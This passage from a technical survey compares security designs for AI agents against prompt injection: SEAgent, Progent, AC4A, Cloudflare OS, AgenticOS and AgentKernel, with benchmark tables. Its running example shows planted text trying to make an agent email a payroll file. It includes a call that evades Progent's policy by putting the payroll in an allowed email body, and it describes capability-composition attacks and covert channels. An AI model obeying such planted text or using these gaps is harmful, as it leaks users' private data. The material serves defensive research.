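Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on API-Bank instead. In one version, they rewrote each dialogue as a single request and switched SEMemory off. In the other, they kept the dialogues and put the earlier turns into SEMemory. The table gives the share of correct tool calls and arguments:

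| Tools per task | Single request, unprotected | Single request, SEAgent | Dialogue, unprotected | Dialogue, SEAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70.33% | 74.73% | 75.82% | 77.78% |
| 2 | 79.27% | 71.34% | 74.39% | 50.00% |
| 3 or more | 63.43% | 67.91% | 66.67% | 77.78% |

The researchers describe the overall loss in the dialogue version, from 72.97% to 68.29%, as modest, but the loss on tasks with two tools was 24 percentage points. They did not report false positives for this version, so it is unclear whether the policies or the memory component caused the loss.

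In the single-request version, SEAgent blocked harmless work only twice. Both times, the agent had consulted Wikipedia through a tool labelled unfiltered before trying to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling the Wikipedia tool as trusted. That would remove the false alarms but also the protection, since anyone can edit Wikipedia. The count is low partly because many of API-Bank's tools are local, and the policy on external results does not cover what they return.

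The last test used travel and mortgage tasks from a benchmark by Amazon Web Services (AWS), with teams of nine and five agents:

| Task | Measure | Unprotected | SEAgent |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Travel | Goals achieved | 71.97% | 74.24% |
| Travel | Tokens used | 4,711 | 3,181 |
| Mortgage | Goals achieved | 52.46% | 63.11% |
| Mortgage | Tokens used | 5,199 | 3,172 |

The largest gain in goals achieved was 10.7 percentage points, and the largest saving was about 39% of tokens, both on mortgage tasks. The savings come from SEMemory, which gives each agent only selected parts of the history. A language model simulated the tools in this benchmark, and their descriptions had too little detail for labelling the tools, so Ji and colleagues switched off policy enforcement. The results therefore show that SEMemory can save more tokens than it uses in long conversations, but they don't measure how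 the access rules affect token use or goals achieved.

### The default to allow

SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches, so it permits any flow that the rule writers did not foresee. This departs from the principle of fail-safe defaults.

For example, the designers label InjecAgent's terminal tool as local and its output as unfiltered. The policy on planted text applies only to external tools, so if an agent used the terminal to read a hostile file in a downloaded software project, that policy would not stop it from acting on the file. Policy-analysis software might miss this gap. According to *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026), such analysis can find conflicting rules and rules that never apply, but cannot determine whether a valid policy expresses what its owner intended.

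*Sapien* (2026) uses a stricter test that would expose more gaps of this kind. It assumes that a hijacked agent can make any sequence of calls that the policy allows, even if no real model would make them. By this measure, Sapien's policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of AgentDojo's 949 attacks. Blocking about four fifths of the rest would have required a judgment about meaning, and in some of these the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted document. Ji and colleagues' result of zero differs because it counts only what one model attempted.

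Refusing flows by default would block unforeseen ones, but someone would then have to write a permission for every legitimate flow. *AgentBouncer* observes that fixed rules for open-ended software work are often too loose, too strict or both.

### Labels from a model

SEAgent's checks are deterministic, but each decision depends on the labels. Ji and colleagues recommend that developers supply these labels. For their tests, they had OpenAI's o1 model propose labels from the tools' descriptions, which people then corrected.

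On InjecAgent's 80 tools, Cohen's kappa between the model's labels and those of human annotators was 0.95 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Of the five labels, sensitivity had the lowest kappa, 0.77, and all four policies use it. When the model and the annotators disagreed about sensitivity, the model usually chose the stricter label, which risks unnecessary refusals. But it rated a tool for opening web pages as low, while the annotators chose moderate because the tool could lead the user to a phishing site. With the model's label, the policies would let planted text make the agent open any page.

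SEAgent's security therefore depends partly on human review, which someone has to repeat whenever a user adds a tool. The labels also stay fixed while the system runs, so a trusted agent that starts to behave strangely remains trusted. Finer labels can make a system safer, but they create more room for error. When *SafeFlow* went from 4 labels to 14, attack success fell from 22.1% to 8.9%, but false positives rose from 5.4% to 7.4%.

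### Trust in the tools

SEAgent also assumes that each tool does what its description says. The graph records the call and the result, but not what happens inside the tool. Siu and colleagues give the example of a shopping tool that receives a correct order, redirects the goods to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. Every label and path would look normal during such an attack.

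Tools that work as described can also hide information flows if they are powerful enough. A single terminal command can read a private file and send it to another machine, and SEAgent would register one call to one tool. Complete mediation would require checking both the read and the transfer. Palumbo and colleagues state complete mediation as a condition of FORGE's guarantee, which does not cover network connections that an agent's code opens outside the monitored functions.

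The host's kernel can detect these accesses, even when a malicious tool makes them. *ClawLess* (2026) translates a policy about files and permissions into checks on system calls. These checks can detect that a program is deleting a file, but not whether the user's task requires the deletion. To address this, *AgentBouncer* has a language model judge system calls in light of the current task. In its example, a malicious tool performed the software check it advertised but also tried to delete something. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its work. But this makes a language model part of the trusted computing base, which SEAgent's fixed rules were meant to avoid.

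## Progent and AC4A: permissions limited to one task

SEAgent applies the same four policies whatever the user asks for, so it can stop an agent from answering a message even when the user asked the agent to answer it. Progent and AC4A aim to give an agent only the permissions its current task needs.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) makes an optimistic case for limiting an agent's permissions to one task. Organizations usually attach permissions to job roles because reissuing an employee's permissions for every task would be impractical. But an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the necessary permissions when someone assigns it. Even a highly capable agent then can't misuse credentials the task doesn't require, because it never receives them.

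The text may not contain enough information, though. In the report task, the user's request doesn't specify which report or who should get it. The agent's software doesn't supply this information either, because a language model can compute so many functions that it represents all possible programs at once, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* notes.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which a designer can limit an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a particular tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority it passes to other agents. Progent mainly restricts tools and their arguments. AC4A restricts access to the resources behind the tools, and it can also hide parts of a web page from an agent.

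### Progent's rules and the check at each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the call's arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern.

Before each tool call, ordinary software collects the rules for that tool and tests the "forbid" rules first. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome. If no rule's conditions hold, Progent blocks the call, following the principle of fail-safe defaults, whereas SEAgent would allow it.

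When Progent blocks a call, a fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message with the reason for the refusal and a reminder of the task. The default is to return the message, which lets the agent look for a permitted way to finish. In an early test on medical records, a hand-written rule stopped an agent from deleting a database, and the agent then rewrote its code and completed the user's task.

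An organization, a developer and a user can each add fixed rules, ranked by priority, that hold for every task. Task-specific rules apply only to calls that the fixed rules leave undecided.

Progent can run inside the agent's software or as a proxy between the agent and its tools. The proxy requires no changes to the agent, but it does not provide complete mediation because it cannot check built-in tools that the agent calls directly.

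### A policy for the report task

Suppose that Dana sent the message and wants the Q3 report. In Progent's notation, a policy for the task could be:

```
allow get_last_message when { true }
allow find_file when { true }
allow send_email when {
    recipient == "dana@example.com" and
    attachment == "Q3 report.pdf"
}
```

An agent that followed the outsider's instruction might make this call, which Progent would block because it matches no rule:

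```
send_email(recipient="outsider@example.net", attachment="payroll.xlsx")
```

But this harmful call fits the policy:

```
send_email(recipient="dana@example.com", attachment="Q3 report.pdf",
           body="<contents of payroll.xlsx>")
```

The agent can open any file with `find_file`, and the email rule has no condition on the body. A stricter rule could require an empty body, but then the agent could not add a covering note.

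Someone who had read Dana's message could write this policy by hand, but Shi and colleagues have a model write the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads any outside data. The model does not yet have Dana's address or the file's name. The agent cannot finish the task if the policy leaves out `send_email`, but a policy that allows `send_email` with any arguments permits the outsider's call as well as the one Dana needs.

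Progent therefore updates the policy as the task proceeds. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change. It does this without seeing the call's result, which could contain planted text. If it decides a change might be needed, it reads the result and proposes a new policy.

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, then compares the two policies. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old policy P allows, the new policy P′ is a narrowing when

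A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches, tool by tool, for a call that P′ allows and P blocks. If it finds none, Progent applies the new policy automatically. Otherwise the new policy is an expansion and needs approval. The operator can leave approval to a person, set rules for particular tools, or have Progent accept or reject every expansion. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

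A policy can meet this guarantee and still not suit the task. If the initial policy allows emails to anyone, the model should narrow the rule to Dana and the Q3 report after reading Dana's message. But the message also contains the outsider's sentence, and a model that followed it might narrow the rule to the outsider's address and the payroll file. The solver would accept that change because the old policy already allowed the call. If the initial policy omits `send_email`, any later rule for email expands the policy, and the approver has to recognize the right recipient and file.

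### Tests of Progent

Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o both to run the agents and to write the policies. For AgentDojo, they added a hand-written policy that let agents use non-sensitive tools that only read data. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, they tested hand-written and model-written policies separately. The table gives the attack success rates:

| Benchmark | Source of the policies | Without Progent | With Progent |
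|---|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo | Model, initial policy only | 39.9% | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Model, with updates, plus the hand-written policy | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | Model | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | People | 70.3% | 0.0% |

In the Progent paper's tests, agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. The hand-written policies reduced successful attacks on ASB to zero because they allowed only trusted tools, and the attacks there depended on malicious ones. When a model wrote the policies instead, it had no list of trusted tools. In an earlier version of the paper, most of its failures involved malicious tools that looked very similar to legitimate ones.

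In the AgentDojo tests, Progent accepted every expansion of permissions, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. The results therefore provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, and the low attack success rate depends on how well GPT-4o wrote the policies.

In the earlier version of the paper, the effect of updates depended on the model. With GPT-4o, they raised task completion in AgentDojo's Slack tasks from 61.9% to 90.5%, because some necessary calls could not be predicted from the request. With four other models, including o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, updates barely improved task completion and let substantially more attacks succeed. Even with GPT-4o, planted text aimed at the policy writer raised attack success on the banking tasks from 2.8% to 12.5%.

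*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the same concern, that an update based on a hostile tool result may loosen the policy. The solver now prevents this from happening silently, but only if the approver does not accept everything.

Writing policies also takes time. In the earlier version, an average AgentDojo task took 13.25 seconds. The agent's own work took 4.50 seconds, writing the initial policy took 1.55, updating it took 7.20, and checking calls against it took 0.002.

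Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, and they place such attacks outside Progent's scope. An agent that has to book a hotel needs permission to do so, and that permission also allows the wrong booking.

In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) independently tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers caution that they tried only one such attack, made by hand, on a weak model.

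Progent reduced task completion much more on *AgentDyn*, whose tasks all require the agent to revise its plan:

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, Progent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 53.33% | 6.67% | 37.80% | 1.69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.67% | 25.00% | 20.61% | 1.59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.00% | 13.33% | 11.89% | 0.00% |
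| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.00% | 3.33% | 11.91% | 0.52% |

*AgentDyn* attributes the loss to errors in the policies. Its tasks offer an average of 33 tools and take about seven steps, compared with 20 tools and 3.5 steps in AgentDojo. With more tools, Progent had more trouble assigning the right permissions, and the mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, so the benchmark rarely exposes this problem. Attack rates on *AgentDyn* were low partly because the agents could do so little. All four models are now old, and a current one might write better policies.

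### AC4A: permissions on resources

Progent attaches its conditions to individual tools, so two tools that can open the same file each need their own rule. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the resource instead. Each application arranges its resources in a tree, like folders on a disk. A calendar might use years, months and days. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading `Year(2026)::Month(June)`, and covers everything below that place.

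When an agent calls an application's API (the interface through which programs use it), a "permission function" supplied by the application translates the call into the permissions it needs. For each action, AC4A then subtracts the permissions H₁ to Hₙ that the agent holds from the need N, and allows the call only if nothing remains:

N − (H₁ ∪ … ∪ Hₙ) = ∅

For agents that use a browser, a configuration file links parts of a web page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A places dark boxes over the parts that the agent has no permission for. Parts that the file does not mention stay visible and usable. Most of these are harmless, such as logos and headings, but the default also exposes any private data that the file's writer overlooked.

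For the report task, the user could grant these permissions, assuming that the mail and drive applications define suitable trees:

```
Mailbox(inbox)::Recent(1), read
Directory(?), list
Directory(reports)::File(Q3 report.pdf), read
Mailbox(outbox)::Recipient(dana@example.com), create
```

The question mark is a wildcard, and the "list" action would let the agent search file names without opening the files. AC4A lets applications define such actions, but some might not. In one of Sharma and Grossman's demonstrations, a call that lists all past games needs permission to read every game. If the drive treated searches the same way, the agent would need permission to read the payroll file just to find the report.

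With the permissions above, AC4A would block this call, so the agent could not copy the payroll data into an email:

```
read_file(path="hr/payroll.xlsx")
```

It would allow this one, even if the user had approved nothing:

```
send_email(recipient="dana@example.com", body="Approved, please pay.")
```

The permission covers the email's recipient but not its content. It also lasts until someone removes it, so the agent could send this message long after the report task has ended. Sharma and Grossman give a similar example, in which an agent gets permission to modify an event and later uses it to delete another event on the same day. They suggest permissions that expire after one use, but AC4A does not yet have them. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out more generally that a system may still permit a call after the evidence for it is out of date.

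Users can create permissions in a dashboard, or they can describe them in ordinary language and review a model's translation. AC4A has four modes for handling a refusal. The agent can ask the user for the missing permission, look for a way to proceed without it, or have a model propose a permission for the user to approve. In the fourth mode, called YOLO, a model creates the missing permission without asking the user, and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond keeping a log.

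The AC4A paper demonstrated the system with a game and a flight booking, using GPT-5.4-mini. In the booking, permission to read the calendar for June 2026 did not let the agent read July or add an event in June. The agent could search for flights, but it needed further permissions to book one or read the user's credit card. The same permissions worked through the APIs and in the browser on Outlook Calendar and Expedia.

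Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests themselves and report no attack success or task completion rates. Their demonstrations show that AC4A enforces the permissions it receives, but not how often users would grant the right ones or how many tasks would fail because a permission was missing.

AC4A also depends on the applications' descriptions of their own resources. If a permission function maps a call to reading January when the call also reads part of February, AC4A checks only for permission to read January. Sharma and Grossman consider such mapping errors the main practical limitation. They wrote the configuration for Outlook without Microsoft's involvement, and a redesign of the page could make it outdated. AC4A's permissions also can't easily express a limit such as "purchases under $200", which takes a single condition in Progent.

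### Errors in model-written permissions

Sharma and Grossman leave open how to find the right permissions for a task. Models can propose them, but on AuthBench, a benchmark that Tu and Tu (2026) describe in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, frontier models both omitted access that the task required and granted access that it did not need. *Trust Is Not a Score* concludes that authority cannot be adjusted along a single scale. Making a model more cautious might remove some excess permissions but block more legitimate work.

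*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) measured errors in rules that a model wrote in Rego, a language for access policies. When the model wrote each policy in a single step, 62.5% of the policies meant to deny an action were wrong. The model also omitted the necessary condition from 60% of policies that depended on ownership and 44% of those that depended on status. In a typical error, a rule for "the assigned nurse" gave access to every nurse. The rules were syntactically valid, so a compiler would not catch these mistakes. The single-step method was the baseline for the paper's improved method, and the rules were an organization's standing policies rather than permissions for an agent's task. The same mistake in the report task would replace "the person who sent this message" with "anyone in the address book".

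Software that does not interpret ordinary language makes different mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) examined 22 runs in which its system raised a false alarm. In 15, the user had authorized the recipient only in free text, which the list of approved recipients did not reflect. Others came from ambiguity. In one, a user asked an agent to post to a website and the agent posted to one of its subpages, which was acceptable only if the permission covered the whole site.

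A broad policy would matter less if agents used only the privileges they needed. The benchmark in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tests whether they do by offering them several tools that could each do the job. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases.

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (2025) proposes making access control part of the agent's own reasoning instead of an external gate. Tu and Tu's results suggest that training can help. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,500 tasks, penalizing it for using more authority than each task required. On 500 other synthetic tasks in the same test environment, the share of runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed more of the tasks safely. Tu and Tu reported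 the full results for the best of three training runs. They recommend using such training alongside permission checks and sandboxes, not in place of them.

### Trusting the policy writer

Progent's checker is deterministic and small, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. But if a model writes the policy, it can mistakenly authorize a harmful call, and the checker will allow it. The model is then part of the trusted computing base, and Narisetty and colleagues note that this makes it harder to meet the requirement that the mechanism be verifiable.

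Progent keeps untrusted text away from the model when it writes the initial policy, which reduces the risk of manipulation. But the model may still misunderstand the request, and in the report task it has to read Dana's message before it can write a narrow rule.

A person could review each policy but may not look closely. Shi and colleagues' test of manual approval assumed that the user would reject any attempt to add a malicious address. Tu and Tu report that, in practice, Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, but users who approve nearly every prompt have little reason to expect a bad one.

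Anthropic then added a mode to its coding agent, Claude Code, in which model-based classifiers approve actions. In Anthropic's own test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and an outside test found a miss rate as high as 81%. If a classifier like this approved Progent's expansions, the trusted computing base would contain two models, one to write the policy and another to approve it.

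## Cloudflare OS, AgenticOS and AgentKernel: capabilities and records of what was read

Progent and AC4A let an agent request anything and then refuse whatever its permissions do not cover. In a capability system, an agent can use only the resources it has been given and has no way to address others. Cloudflare, a network and computing services company, built its agent platform, Cloudflare OS, on this principle and added a log of everything agents read. Two research designs from 2026 develop the same ideas. AgenticOS ties each capability to the purpose of a task, and AgentKernel tracks the origin of data as a kernel service.

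Cloudflare OS is a browser workspace where employees ask agents to do research, write documents and build small apps. It runs as an application on Cloudflare's cloud. The developers write in their README, quoted in *An agent workspace built on Cloudflare Workers*, that it is "not a traditional computer operating system". According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare OS* (2026), lead architect Kenton Varda defends the name by arguing that the platform allocates computing work, isolates processes and enforces capabilities.

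In *Cloudflare OS*, Jones and Carter trace the design to a problem with the first version, which Cloudflare gave to all its staff in May 2026. Agents in that version reached company systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to call tools on outside services. MCP showed which tools an agent could call, but not which data it had read. Once employees began sharing workspaces, a shared result could expose information the recipient had no right to see. Cloudflare rebuilt the platform to solve this, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its open-source release in August.

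### How an agent gets access

Every agent and app in Cloudflare OS starts with no access to anything. If an agent needs a project in an issue tracker, it asks, and a person grants or denies the request. The platform then places an object in the environment where the agent's code runs, and the code can make calls such as this one:

```js
await env.PROJECT.listIssues({ teamId: "ENG", state: "open" })
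```

`env.PROJECT` is a typed binding, meaning its type fixes the operations it offers. It gives access to one resource under one policy. It is a capability in Hardy's sense, which CaMeL's labels are not.

The agent never holds the password or access token for the tracker, so a planted instruction cannot make it reveal one. It also has no other route to the tracker. The server part of an app runs with outbound networking off, the browser part runs in a sandboxed frame, and both can reach the internet only through bindings.

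A program called a Gatekeeper holds the credential. Each Gatekeeper controls access to one external service and contains code specific to that service, so its rules can be much more specific than "may use GitHub". For example, Jones and Carter describe an agent that may read the issues in a single repository but not the source code, and that needs a person's approval before it merges a change. A Gatekeeper can also mask particular fields and limit how often an agent makes requests. It records each read and carries out every action that has an effect outside the platform.

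Each document or app also runs as a separate instance with its own sandbox and database. Many users cannot review the code that agents write for them, so Varda aimed to make flaws in that code harmless. A bug in one document's code cannot expose another document, because the code has no access to it. InfoQ cautions that someone may configure a Gatekeeper's grants wrongly. The platform would still enforce a grant that was too broad.

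### Why capabilities are not enough for an agent

Capabilities protect Hardy's compiler because a user who can only name the billing file cannot give the compiler the power to write to it. The compiler's code also determines which capability is used for each purpose. The compiler writes usage statistics with its own capability and debugging output with the one the user supplied. User input cannot change this unless the code has a flaw.

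Because of the first property, a message that mentions the payroll file cannot cause an agent to open it unless someone has given the agent a capability for that file. In the report task, an agent with a capability for only the Q3 report could not send anything else from the drive, but someone would have to read Dana's message before knowing which capability to grant.

The second property does not carry over, because no programmer has fixed what the agent does with each capability. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a public bug report using a customer database. The agent needs one capability to read the database and another to post on the public tracker. The model reads the bug report and the customer records in the same context before writing the reply. If the report contains a planted instruction to include customers' details, the agent may follow it without exceeding either capability.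 The harm comes from moving data from the database to the public tracker.

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a capability-composition attack. In the paper's example, an agent fetches data, has a model summarize it, writes the summary to an approved document and uploads the document. Each call would pass if checked alone, so the system also has to track where data came from and where it goes next.

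### The dashboard

Cloudflare uses such a record mainly for sharing. In Jones and Carter's example, an agent reads a sensitive table and uses it to build a live dashboard, which its owner then shares. *Data Read by Agents* (2026), an independent analysis of the source code, gives a more detailed version. Alice, the head of human resources, may read the payroll database, but Bob, a team manager, may not. Alice's agent calculates the team's average salary, and she sends Bob a link to the workspace.

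A check on tool calls does not help here. It approved the read because Alice was entitled to the data, and Bob's visit does not trigger another read because the dashboard already contains the result.

In Cloudflare OS, the Gatekeeper reports each read to a component called the Overseer, which plays the part of the kernel. The Overseer adds the resource and the permission it requires to a list kept with the workspace. If O(w) is the set of resources that agents have read in workspace w, and R(u) is the set that user u may read, then u may open the workspace only if

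O(w) ⊆ R(u)

When Bob opens the link, the Overseer uses his credentials to check with the original service whether he can access each resource on the list. The list includes payroll, which Bob cannot access, so he cannot open the workspace. A colleague of Alice's with access to payroll could. Because the Overseer checks when someone opens the link, the result reflects any changes in access since the agent read the data.

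The order of events can also be reversed. If Bob already shares the workspace when Alice asks her agent to look at payroll, a check at the door comes too late. The Overseer therefore allows the agent to read a new resource r only if

r ∈ R(u) for every user u who shares the workspace

It refuses the payroll read, even though Alice herself has access. For sources that only the owner may read, it allows the read but then blocks new collaborators from joining the workspace and stops retrieval from the public web. These rules follow Cloudflare's principle for its own staff that using AI should never give a person more permission in the company's systems.

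The platform does not examine what the dashboard shows, so no wording or formatting can get around the check. This also makes the check crude. The platform would refuse Bob the dashboard even if the average salary were harmless to reveal, and it would refuse him an unrelated document in the same workspace.

The log also has to be complete. *Data Read by Agents* points out that the platform's core cannot force a Gatekeeper to report every read, and that a Gatekeeper could miss a record when results arrive in several pages or come from a cache. Every Gatekeeper is therefore part of the trusted computing base, including those a company writes for its own systems.

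Data can also leave through web fetches, model calls and published app templates. Each has separate controls, and no common check covers everything that goes out. A template, which Cloudflare calls a blueprint, contains an app's code but not its data, conversation history or credentials. When someone exports a template, the platform does not check the recipient against the log, so a salary figure that the agent had written into the code would be exported too.

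The report task ends with an email whose recipient never opens a workspace, so the test that stopped Bob would not run. Protection would depend on the mail Gatekeeper, which could ask the user to approve the message, or on a rule that limits what an agent may send after reading certain data.

Neither the announcement nor the source-code analysis reports results from attacks on the platform or how many legitimate requests it refused. InfoQ reports that non-technical staff built more than 4,000 tools within 30 days, which shows that people found the platform useful. Some of that use may predate the log, which is part of the rebuilt version.

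### Reads that restrict later writes

Jones and Carter describe a second use of the log. After an agent has read sensitive data, the platform can stop it from writing to certain places, inviting collaborators, passing work to another agent or contacting outside services. In the bug report example, the agent could no longer post publicly once it had read the customer database. This would prevent the leak whatever the model does, but it would also block the reply the user asked for.

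Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a reference architecture on Cloudflare's blog, works out how such a rule could operate. A policy lists the protected reads in advance and the capabilities that the agent loses after each one. If C(t) is the set of capabilities the agent has at step t, and D(r) is the set that the policy removes after a read of resource r, then

C(t+1) = C(t) − D(r)

The set can only shrink during a task, so Silverlock calls the mechanism the Trust Ratchet. It resembles Progent's monotonic confinement, but a read triggers the narrowing, and no model determines how much the set shrinks.

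An agent may be doing several things in parallel, so if it received the sensitive data before every part of the system had applied the restriction, a request already under way could carry the data out. The harness therefore holds back the data until each enforcement point has confirmed that the restriction is in place. If one fails to confirm, the agent does not get the data.

Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It downloads a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. Once the agent has read protected data, it can still post to the finance channel but can no longer contact the processor or a vendor's support desk. It must therefore download the settlement report before opening the ledgers.

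Starting a new task would restore the lost capabilities but not get around the rule, because the new task can receive the protected data only under a label at least as strict as the original, unless an authorized step has lowered the label. Silverlock acknowledges that a broad policy will deny harmless work along with harmful work, and proposes using the denials as evidence when someone revises the permissions for future tasks. The ratchet leaves the remaining outputs to other controls, so it would not stop a planted instruction from putting a false total in the summary for the finance team.

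### AgenticOS: capabilities tied to a purpose

Cloudflare's bindings specify a resource and the operations allowed on it. Zhao and colleagues, mostly at Tencent, argue that this is still the wrong unit of permission for an agent. A user authorizes a task, such as summarizing a project's experimental results, but a conventional operating system gives the agent's process general powers to read files, open connections and start programs. An attacker who takes over the agent can combine these powers to do things far outside the task.

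In AgenticOS, each agent begins with a Manifest, a structured declaration of what its task involves. The Manifest lists the documents the agent may read, the places it may write to, the network addresses and tools it needs, and the steps that require a person's confirmation. It also states which kinds of input may flow to which outputs.

A component called the Weaver checks the agent's code against the Manifest and builds a runtime that contains only the declared operations. If the Manifest does not mention the network, the runtime has no function for using it. The agent never gets general system calls for opening files, creating connections or starting programs. It gets narrower operations, such as `ReadDeclaredDoc` and `SendMessage`.

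A network capability covers a domain, a path within it, a method (such as reading or posting), a type of data and a budget. The system issues it as a token bound to the agent's identity, its Manifest and the current chain of requests, so the agent cannot use it in another task. This would remove the leftover permissions that were a problem in AC4A.

When the agent makes a call, a policy component called the Logic Shutter checks the token, the Manifest, the labels on the data involved, the remaining budget, earlier calls and any confirmation the step requires. If the call passes, a separate gateway carries it out. The gateway holds the credentials and handles the network protocols, much like Cloudflare's Gatekeepers. Underneath, a very small kernel isolates the agents from one another, schedules them and certifies what each one was running when it started.

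The Logic Shutter compares a call with the fields of the Manifest, which may not match what the user wanted or what the agent is doing, so the paper's term "intent" is too strong for what the mechanism checks. Zhao and colleagues accept that no procedure can determine the purpose of arbitrary code. An agent might declare data analysis and then use the same operations for something else, which they call intent drift. They propose restricting high-risk agents to a language that can express only the declared operations, and monitoring other agents more closely.

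Another difficulty is where the Manifest comes from. Zhao and colleagues have the agent submit it, but their security assumptions require it to come from a trusted management system. Like Progent's initial policy, a Manifest written before the report task would lack Dana's address and the file's name. Zhao and colleagues suggest requiring confirmation before the agent sends email.

The Weaver would guard against harmful combinations by searching for paths that lead from sensitive input through a model to an outside recipient. Labels would travel with the data so that the system could block such a flow, remove the sensitive parts or ask a person. Some leaks would remain, because an agent can convey information through the length or timing of permitted messages, or through its choice among several acceptable phrasings. Padding messages to a fixed size and sending them at fixed intervals would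 reduce these leaks, but Zhao and colleagues do not expect to eliminate them.

AgenticOS is a conceptual design with no reported implementation or measurements. Zhao and colleagues expect each call to have more overhead than an ordinary system call because it may pass through several isolated components. Existing software would also need changes to run inside the agent's environment.

### AgentKernel: provenance as a kernel service

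*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the agent may behave like an adversary, and places the model, the agent's code and the framework that runs it outside the trusted computing base. The agent can reach models, tools and stored data only through three adapters that the kernel controls.

The arrangement fails if the agent has another way to reach the same resources, such as a forgotten access key. Zou and colleagues report a similar problem in AIOS, where agents submitted to the server run in the same process as the kernel and can skip the system-call layer. AgentKernel's guarantees depend on there being no such path, and whoever installs the system has to make sure of that.

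As Pant and colleagues argued, nothing inside a model reliably preserves the origin of a piece of text. AgentKernel therefore records provenance outside the model. The kernel tags every piece of content with its source, time of arrival and level of trust before the model receives it. The tags stay with anything the agent stores in memory, and the kernel checks them again when the agent calls a tool.

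To decide on a call, the kernel combines the permissions set by the agent's developer, those set by the organization operating it, and those that fit the current context. The agent may do only what all three allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

A permissive policy therefore cannot override a stricter one. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent's permissions must also be a subset of the first's. But the intersection still allows anything that all three policies allow. In the report task, that would probably include reading the drive and sending email, which is all that the outsider's instruction requires.

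Fixed rules decide most calls, and a language model checks whether ambiguous or high-impact ones fit the user's goal. The kernel then determines which files and network addresses the tool may use. Before the tool starts, the kernel installs this list in the host's kernel through eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checking programs there. The limits also apply to any program the tool launches. They would catch a malicious tool that accepts a proper request and then opens other files, whereas SEAgent would miss it.

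Zou and colleagues also address label creep, which SEAgent limits by clearing its agents' contexts between requests. They give each piece of data one label for integrity and one for secrecy. Under the simplest rule, everything from a session takes the worst value of each:

| Source | Integrity | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| A preference the user stated | Trusted | Public |
| A private email | Trusted | Secret |
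| An excerpt from a web page | Untrusted | Public |
| The whole session | Untrusted | Secret |

No single source in this session is both untrusted and secret, but everything the agent remembers from the session is labelled both. If the user had said that they prefer aisle seats, the agent could not tell an airline, because the preference would count as secret, or rely on it for an important decision, because it would count as untrusted. Each new source can only make the session's label stricter. Similarly, each read in Cloudflare's log can only reduce the number of people who may open the workspace.

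AgentKernel labels each memory separately to avoid this. It divides the conversation into segments of known origin, extracts possible memories and identifies the segments that support each one. It then looks for the least restrictive label under which the memory remains valid, within a set tolerance. Only the user's statement supports the aisle-seat preference, so that memory stays trusted and public.

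A memory can have more than one such label. Suppose the private email and the web page both give the date of a conference. The email alone would support a trusted, secret memory, and the web page alone would support an untrusted, public one. Neither label is stricter than the other in both respects, so the kernel keeps both instead of merging them into "untrusted and secret".

The finer labels are useful only if the kernel attributes each memory to the right segments. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, so that a memory derived from a web page receives too trusted a label. They accept this risk, which a session-wide label would avoid, in return for a usable memory, and rely on the eBPF limits as a second defence. Those limits would help if the poisoned memory led to a file or address that the tool may not use, but not if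 it led to a permitted action, because, as Zou and colleagues observe, checks on system calls cannot distinguish a write based on sound reasoning from one based on a poisoned memory.

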